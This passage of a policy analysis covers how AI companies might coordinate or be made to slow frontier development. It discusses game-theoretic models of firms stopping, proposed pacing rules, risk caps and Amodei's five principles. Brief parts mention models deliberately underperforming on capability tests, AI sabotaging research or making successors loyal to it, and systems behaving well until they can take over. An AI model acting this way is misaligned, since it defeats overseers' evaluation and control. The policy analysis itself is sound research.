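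They would both prefer to stop earlier. When they advance together, profits grow at only 25% a year, so the best moment for a joint stop comes after 4.0 years, with a total risk of 39%. But an agreement to stop then would fall apart without enforcement, because either firm could gain by carrying on alone. (Both figures are very high because a firm in the model loses only its profits in a disaster. One that cared about everybody else would stop much sooner.)

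After 5.8 years the problem changes, because each firm now wants to stop if the other does. With perfect information, both stop, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and, with no competitor advancing, will prefer to stop too.

This helps settle an argument about the July letter. Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing regardless of what the others do. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that the danger had become so great that a company should stop on its own, which would also make it easier for others to stop. Both can be right at different times. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms face something like a prisoner's dilemma while the danger is low relative to the profits from further progress, and a situation closer to Irving's once the danger is high. The two sides disagree mainly about how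 dangerous frontier development already is.

### Learning late that a rival has stopped

In practice a company may not know for months whether its rival has stopped, so Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay to their model before each company finds out. During the delay, the company that has stopped loses business to a rival that is still improving, and it remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. If a disaster would come after one year on average and a stop takes six months on average to notice, the chance that the disaster comes first is one in three. If noticing takes one month on average, the chance is about 8%.

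The values below use Fudenberg and Koh's example of a very dangerous technology, in which a disaster is expected after a year of further development. They are measured in years of the firm's current profits and assume an average delay of six months.

| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The rival has already stopped, and the firm stops when it notices | 8.1 |
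| The firm stops first, and the rival stops when it notices | 6.3 |
| Both continue until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops and the rival never does | 0.7 |

Each firm would much rather stop first than race to disaster, but would prefer that its rival stop first. Each may therefore hold out for a while, and the technology advances further than either wants. If firms learn quickly that a rival has stopped, they gain little by holding out, so they don't do it for long. If they learn very slowly, both may race forever, because neither expects its rival to notice a stop in time. In this example, that can happen only if the average delay in learning of a stop is longer than 15 years, which suggests that slow detection alone is not a serious obstacle when the danger is this great.

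### Three levels of trust

Doubt about the rival's intentions does more harm. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. "Trust" is the chance a firm gives to its rival not being like this. It has three levels:

- When trust is low, both firms always race until the disaster. A firm that stopped would probably be sacrificing itself for nothing.
- At intermediate trust there are two possible outcomes. If each firm expects the other to stop at an agreed moment, both stop. If neither expects it, both race, because stopping first is still too risky.
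- When trust is high, it pays to stop first rather than race forever. Two willing firms may still hold out for a time, but the chance that they never stop falls quickly as trust grows.

At intermediate levels, more transparency can make agreement harder. Suppose two firms have agreed to stop on 1 January, but neither is sure the other will. One could secretly continue until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If confirmation takes years, this is dangerous, because the firm's own work prolongs the risk while it waits. Faster confirmation makes waiting less risky, and so more attractive. Both firms reason this way, so each waits for the other and neither stops.

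When news arrives faster still, a firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow before much harm is done. The numbers below come from applying Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same dangerous technology.

| Average delay in noticing a stop | Both race if trust is below | Stopping first pays if trust is above | Result when trust is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% | They may stop together or race |
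| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% | Both race |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 11.1% | Both race |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% | Racing forever is no longer certain |
| 3 months | 6.3% | 6.3% | The same, with a better chance of stopping |

At 8% trust, cutting the delay from four years to two makes the agreement fail, and stopping becomes worthwhile again only when the delay is cut to about six months. No amount of transparency helps if trust is below 4.7%. With a six-month delay, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 12% if trust is 20%, and less than 1% if trust is 50%.

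The required trust is low only because the technology is so dangerous. If a disaster took twenty months on average instead of twelve, a firm with a six-month delay would need 19% trust rather than 8% for stopping first to be worthwhile. This supports Irving's claim that greater danger makes it more reasonable to stop alone.

Embedded evaluators could report within days that a company had stopped, which is far shorter than the delays at which transparency does harm. They might also increase trust if they saw a company give up a profitable training run for safety reasons and said so publicly. Announcements that outsiders can check only after a year or two would be a much weaker basis for an agreement.

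### Other models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a simpler race. Several teams each choose once how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. Information can increase the danger here too, but for a different reason. Teams that know they are nearly tied have a strong motive to cut safety, because a small gain in speed could decide the race. Teams in this model can't see a rival stop and then respond, so it can't explain how a stop might spread from one company to another.

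Together the two models suggest that companies can stop more safely when evaluators report that another company has stopped. But if evaluators also report exactly how capable that company's unreleased AI systems are, a rival close behind might hurry.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure to the kind of race Armstrong and his co-authors described. Market structure matters for policy because rules and mergers can change how many companies compete and how much the winner gains. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, mostly assume two equal rivals.

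The New Indian Express describes a model of unequal rivals from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Amodei hopes to prevent this with export controls, but in the model the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and a shortage of chips doesn't change that view. This suggests that Washington should put more effort into showing Beijing evidence of dangerous incidents. It could pursue both policies, though a Chinese government angered by export controls may be less inclined to believe American evidence.

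Fudenberg and Koh's results also depend on the assumption that a stop is permanent and ends the danger. OpenAI's August pauses lasted weeks. If firms can restart, the threat of restarting could sustain an early agreement, because if one firm cheated, its rival would restart. The same threat could also keep both firms racing past the point where they would otherwise have stopped.

If existing AI systems remain dangerous after development stops, firms face state risk as well as transition risk. Stopping would not remove the present danger, so a firm compares its gain from further progress only with how much the danger would grow. No firm would stop because of a danger that is severe but no longer growing. Firms that already expect a disaster also have less future profit to protect, so they may take more risks.

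The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard rate, which may be its least realistic feature. A rival that never stops may be rational but think the danger is small, as the founders of Mechanize do, and seeing a competitor stop would not necessarily change its mind.

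## Rules for pacing AI companies, and what they might achieve

If the US government slowed every American AI company at once, none would have to trust the others to slow down. In August 2026, a week after employees of the frontier companies published their letter, the AI Futures Project described four rules that the government could impose without a deal with China. Its researchers had worked on the proposals for less than a week and called them tentative. They suggested starting with a pause, the simplest rule, and then moving to rules that could work better but are harder to run.

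### Four ways to slow a company down

| Rule | What inspectors must check | Where it adds time to takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | That no chips are training or improving a model | Wherever the pause falls |
| At least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Who is using the chips, and whether the safety research has come out | Mostly at lower capability levels |
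| AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models are doing AI research | Mostly at higher capability levels |
| Each company may run an existential risk of at most 1% a month | How dangerous the company's work is | Wherever assessors find the most danger |

A government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave any spare chips idle. Companies might still stockpile training data for later. Their engineers could also keep finding more efficient ways to run the models, which would add to the overhang.

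The minimum shares would leave 5% of compute for capability research. A company could get around the customer share by having a friendly customer generate training data with its models and send the data back, or by training on records of what customers asked. The Project would forbid both and give auditors enough access inside the company to detect them.

The safety share is harder to check, because most research mixes safety and capability work. The Project therefore wants auditors to check whether the research was published rather than what it was for. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors. But companies may keep their best code and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The Project suggests starting at 5%, so that companies would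 do little harm even if they misused all of it, and raising the share once the publication rules work. In its forecasts, the Project assumes that honest safety research advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them would.

The government would adjust the shares according to how fast capabilities were growing, so companies would have a reason to make their models do badly in tests. The Project thinks auditors could detect this by briefly training a model on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden abilities.

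The nine-month lag would require auditors to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research. If the rule made exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work, a company could describe capability research as one of these. The advantage of a lag is that it becomes more restrictive as the danger grows. A nine-month-old model is slightly worse than the newest one if AI improves slowly, and far worse if it improves quickly. Somebody who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development should therefore expect the rule to be a small burden. The rule would also give the public access to new models before companies could use them to build successors, and delay any opportunity for an AI system to sabotage research or make the next model loyal to itself.

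Under the risk cap, several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would average their estimates. This rule rewards anything that lowers the risk, not only going slowly. A company might choose a design that is ten times less efficient but easier to monitor, or withdraw a model that it caught misbehaving. But companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use a debatable estimate to punish a company it disliked. Breaches of the cap are also harder to prove than breaches of a compute share.

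Like Stein-Perlman, the Project would rather add time late, and a fixed share of compute is a poor way to do this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff in which AI takes about 15 months to make the first half of the progress and three to make the second. A rule that halved the speed throughout would add 18 months, about 15 of them during the first half of the progress.

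In August the Project considered a well-run risk cap ideal, but put it last because it would take longer to prepare. It still favoured simpler rules in December. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, preferred limits on the compute that companies spend on AI research, and thought disputes over whether a model was safe enough were unavoidable given how little anybody knows about measuring the risk. That seems right, since an assessor who can't tell a 1% monthly risk from a 5% one can't enforce a 1% cap.

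### What 1% a month adds up to

The figure of 1% comes from a worked example. The AI Futures Project supposed that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and that a risk cap could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It divided the 40% among three companies and got roughly 1% a month each. The Project said it was highly uncertain and gave the numbers only as an example. Both the 75% and the 40% are judgements that no one has tested.

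A 40% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of $-\ln 0.6$, or about 0.51. For three companies, the average monthly hazard per company is then

$$\frac{0.51}{3 \times 18} \approx 0.9\% \quad \text{over 18 months, or} \quad \frac{0.51}{3 \times 30} \approx 0.6\% \quad \text{over 30.}$$

So 1% is about right only if takeoff still lasts 18 months, and the Project wants the cap to make takeoff longer. If the cap added a year and each company ran a 1% risk in each of the 30 months, the total risk would be about 60%. The Project expects companies to stay well below the cap in the early months and would set it above the average monthly risk. But a monthly cap doesn't limit the total risk unless somebody also limits how long companies may stay close to it.

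A risk of one per cent a month is also very high by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. One per cent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the accident could be human extinction. The Project agrees that the number is enormous, but still thinks companies would struggle to stay below it.

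### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what he wants a law to contain. He still thinks that pausing AI is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first and because he believes people can build AI safely. But he wants companies to slow down enough to do so. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the details of his five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

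- **Risk assessments.** A company assesses a new frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders get roughly the access that employees have.
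- **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable model to improve the next ones. A government agency could lengthen the period.
- **Safety standards that rise with capability.** The government can stop a model that reaches a given capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is a shorter version of the nine-month lag, with an exception for safety work. The capability standards are close to the risk cap. Amodei prefers them to limits on compute but doesn't propose any values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the rules. (Diario TI notes that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state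 laws.)

Anthropic took its own steps, which Amodei called experiments. It delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January or later. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company moved dozens of staff to security, alignment and monitoring, began moving more than a hundred others, and fixed over 18,000 security problems. It also held back the general release of some models until it could detect misuse better.

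*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long these waits would delay superintelligence. Lifland estimates the delay to two earlier milestones.

| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | About 4 months later, for 60 days |
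| Wait of 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |

The estimates are small because researchers can keep using the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest. In September Amodei hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, so the agency would have to make it much longer to achieve that.

Lifland's figures also assume that from January 2027 companies apply the wait to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait.

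The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. In a different model built by Gan, a company would need a lag of 21 months to delay any milestone by a year. Each month of lag therefore delays a milestone by a little over half a month, compared with more than a month and a half in the Project's model. Long lags may work differently from short ones, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap still suggests that precise figures for either are unreliable.

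The delay in pretraining probably matters even less to the frontier. In Lifland's modelling, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Both can be right, since six weeks may erase a large part of Anthropic's lead over its competitors but hardly change when the first dangerous system exists.

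Outsiders can't easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares. The delay is therefore less of a new sacrifice than the headlines implied, but also more believable, since misleading investors is a legal risk.

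Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have not let evaluators see everything employees can, in order to protect trade secrets. He also thinks a company could write a risk assessment that satisfies the law without revealing much. Each of the rules would need a regulator that can demand the missing information and punish companies for withholding it.

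OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's essay. Diario TI reports that the proposal relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves and gives the government no particular role. Such standards could take effect sooner than a law, but each company would still worry that its rivals might not follow them.

### When to begin

Everyone at the AI Futures Project agreed in August that companies should slow down sharply once AI reached the Automated Coder milestone, where it fully automates software engineering. Their median dates for reaching that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether companies should start slowing down immediately. Some thought this would clearly do good on average, while others expected it to make no difference or help slightly.

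The argument against starting early is that it adds much of the extra time before the Automated Coder and less during takeoff. If takeoff is the dangerous period, starting early could use up the American lead over China when that lead is least useful. The Project replies that better security might protect the lead in the meantime.

There are also practical reasons not to wait. A government that plans to act when AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone may change its mind when the time comes. By the time everybody accepts that AI has passed the milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones too. Regulators would be testing rules for the first time during the most dangerous months. All of the Project's researchers therefore wanted a trial immediately, preferably one that required companies to use 5% to 20% of their compute for published safety research.

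By December the Project's position was firmer. Lifland wrote that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe with high confidence, far longer than the American lead would allow. Amodei's essay hardly mentions agreements with other countries, which Lifland takes as a sign that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to be enough.

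The Institute for Progress (IFP) takes nearly the opposite view of timing. In its report on the employees' letter, IFP advises the government to prepare now and slow companies down only if they cross a preset threshold. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that research to serving customers, developing new uses for AI, or making further automation safer.

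A threshold agreed in advance could appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Someone who thinks AI will never automate its own development loses nothing by accepting a rule that applies only if it does. But IFP doesn't say where the thresholds should be, and its review of the evidence shows how hard it might be to tell when AI has crossed one. Anthropic's tests suggested that its models had been improving faster since a recent release, but Epoch's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If a threshold depended on a speed-up, companies and regulators could argue for months about whether it had happened.

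IFP makes 23 recommendations, which it chose to be worth having even if the danger turns out to be small. It wants Congress to give CAISI, the government body that evaluates models, at least $84 million a year, and to require companies to report how they manage the risks of automating AI research. CAISI and the industry would work together to develop ways to verify what chips are doing and to coordinate the construction of a data centre where outsiders could check everything the chips do. American officials would use their talks with China to draft joint guidelines.

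None of the 23 recommendations would itself make a company slow down. IFP also recommends more electricity and easier construction for data centres. That would add compute, and would probably bring advanced AI sooner if the government never set a threshold or didn't act when a company crossed it. The verification work looks most useful, because almost every rule in this section depends on it, including those IFP isn't ready to support.

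### Two promises and one unknown

Gan asks whether a government that slows its own companies can guarantee both that the danger will never exceed some level and that the delay will never be long enough for a rival to catch up. His model is much like the one in his earlier paper. One company divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research, and safety knowledge reduces all later danger. Here the company's compute also doubles every six months.

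Gan takes the 18-month takeoff and its 75% risk from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He limits the hazard to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, which he considers close to the Project's 1%. He also caps the delay of any capability at 12 months relative to full speed, to match the Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, simply running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. The company therefore has to halve the danger 5.8 times before it gets there. If it puts all its compute into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2. Let $a$ be the productivity of safety research compared with the value Gan uses. Then the shortest possible takeoff that respects the limit is

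$$T = \frac{17.2}{a} \text{ months},$$

and the deadline allows 30 (18 months at full speed plus 12 of delay).

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's value | Shortest takeoff within the risk limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months |
| 0.57 | 30 months |
| 0.25 | 5.7 years |
| 0.1 | 14 years |

Below 0.57, the government cannot keep both promises. It can keep the risk limit and let the delay grow to many years, or keep the deadline and accept a greater risk. A government that fixes shares of compute or a lag makes this choice in advance, because such rules largely determine when AI arrives and leave the risk to depend on how well the research goes.

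Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Gan's value implies that one month of research at the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later danger, or about 64% in a year. As in his earlier paper, he derived it by treating the Project's 40% as the result of a 12-month pause. Bostrom tried rates between 10% and 70% a year in his model of AGI. Converted to a monthly rate, 10% a year is about a tenth of Gan's value, and at that rate a government would need at least 14 years to stay within the limit.

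### Learning first and repeating the path

Gan's way to keep both promises uses the growth of compute:

1. For 12 months the company puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't improve its models.
2. By then it has four times as much compute. The capability research that would have taken 50% of its chips a year earlier now takes 12.5%.
3. The company follows its original path of development exactly one year late, and puts the remaining 87.5% of its compute into safety.

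Gan estimates that using 20 times as much compute for safety would make the company learn 2.7 times as fast in the first year and 2.6 times as fast afterwards. The speedup is smaller than the increase in compute because Gan assumes that extra compute has diminishing returns and that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, since staff learn from watching the models they already run.

The plan requires safety research to be at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan's value. This is higher than the theoretical minimum of 0.57, mainly because the plan has to cover transition risk as well as state risk. By Gan's formulas, a true limit of 1% per company would raise the requirement from 0.69 to about 0.77.

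If research productivity is exactly 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75% risk at full speed, but the 75% assumes more productive research. With productivity at 0.69, the full-speed risk would be nearly 90%, so the plan would reduce risk by more than Gan's comparison suggests.

Customers would lose only 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI over five years, even though they would get nothing for the first 30 months. Gan expects AI services to become far more valuable as compute grows and models improve, so most of the five-year value comes near the end.

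Better evidence would greatly reduce what customers lose under the plan. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as Gan's value implies, a company would need to learn for only 7.5 months and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value. A reliable measurement of how much safety research reduces risk would therefore save about nine percentage points of that value, and the government could also use it to determine whether the two promises were possible.

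### What the result depends on

Funding is probably the plan's weakest point. The company has no customers for two and a half years, yet its compute keeps doubling every six months. Frontier companies pay for chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect more revenue. Gan assumes compute grows whatever the rule is. If it grew more slowly, the company would need a larger share of its compute to repeat its path and would have less left for safety. A government could pay for the chips, but that would be a much larger undertaking than passing a rule.

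The plan also requires the company's first-year findings to remain useful. The company spends that year studying a system that can write software, then applies what it learned to one that outperforms the best human experts. If half of the findings don't apply to the later system, the plan needs safety research to be more productive than Gan's value. Christiano's worry that an AI system might behave well until it can take over is a reason to expect that some won't apply.

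The size of the original danger also matters. Forecasters from the group Samotsvety have put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveyed AI researchers typically give a 5% to 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Gan's required productivity stays the same with these lower figures only because he tightens the limit in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the limit stayed at 0.0492 a month, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35. People who think AI is less dangerous than the Project does should therefore find both promises easier to keep.

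Gan also assumes that the company obeys, that the rival does nothing except catch up on schedule, and that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts. If systems at that level stay dangerous for years, the last assumption makes the plan look better than it is.

### Early or late in takeoff

Gan's results conflict with the Project's preference for slowing down late. He weighs learning against exposure, as Bostrom did, and writes the net benefit of a month's pause as

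$$v = mA - w,$$

where $A$ is the hazard still to come, $m$ is the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and $w$ is the hazard of running the present model for another month. At the start of takeoff $A$ is 1.386, $m$ is 0.086 and $w$ is 0.002, so a month's pause saves about 0.117. By month 16 the benefit is negative, because the present model is already dangerous and little of takeoff is left to protect.

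A later pause could still be better if stronger models made safety research more productive, or if early lessons went out of date. Gan tested both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the company moves the compute it uses for capabilities research to safety research.

| Productivity at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to begin | Risk if the pause begins then |
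|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 27% |

Waiting clearly helps only in the last row, and even there it lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%. The Project might answer that a factor of three is too small, since it expects AI systems eventually to do much of the safety research themselves. Gan and the Project also disagree less than they seem to, because month 0 in Gan's model is when the Automated Coder arrives, and that is when everyone at the Project wanted companies to slow down sharply.

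The pause in the first row would break Gan's own limit. Its total risk is only 15%, but most of that comes in the last few months of takeoff, when the risk rises to about 13% a month. A strict monthly cap of 1% per company would forbid this plan, but it would allow three companies to each run a 1% risk every month for 30 months, for a total risk of 60%.
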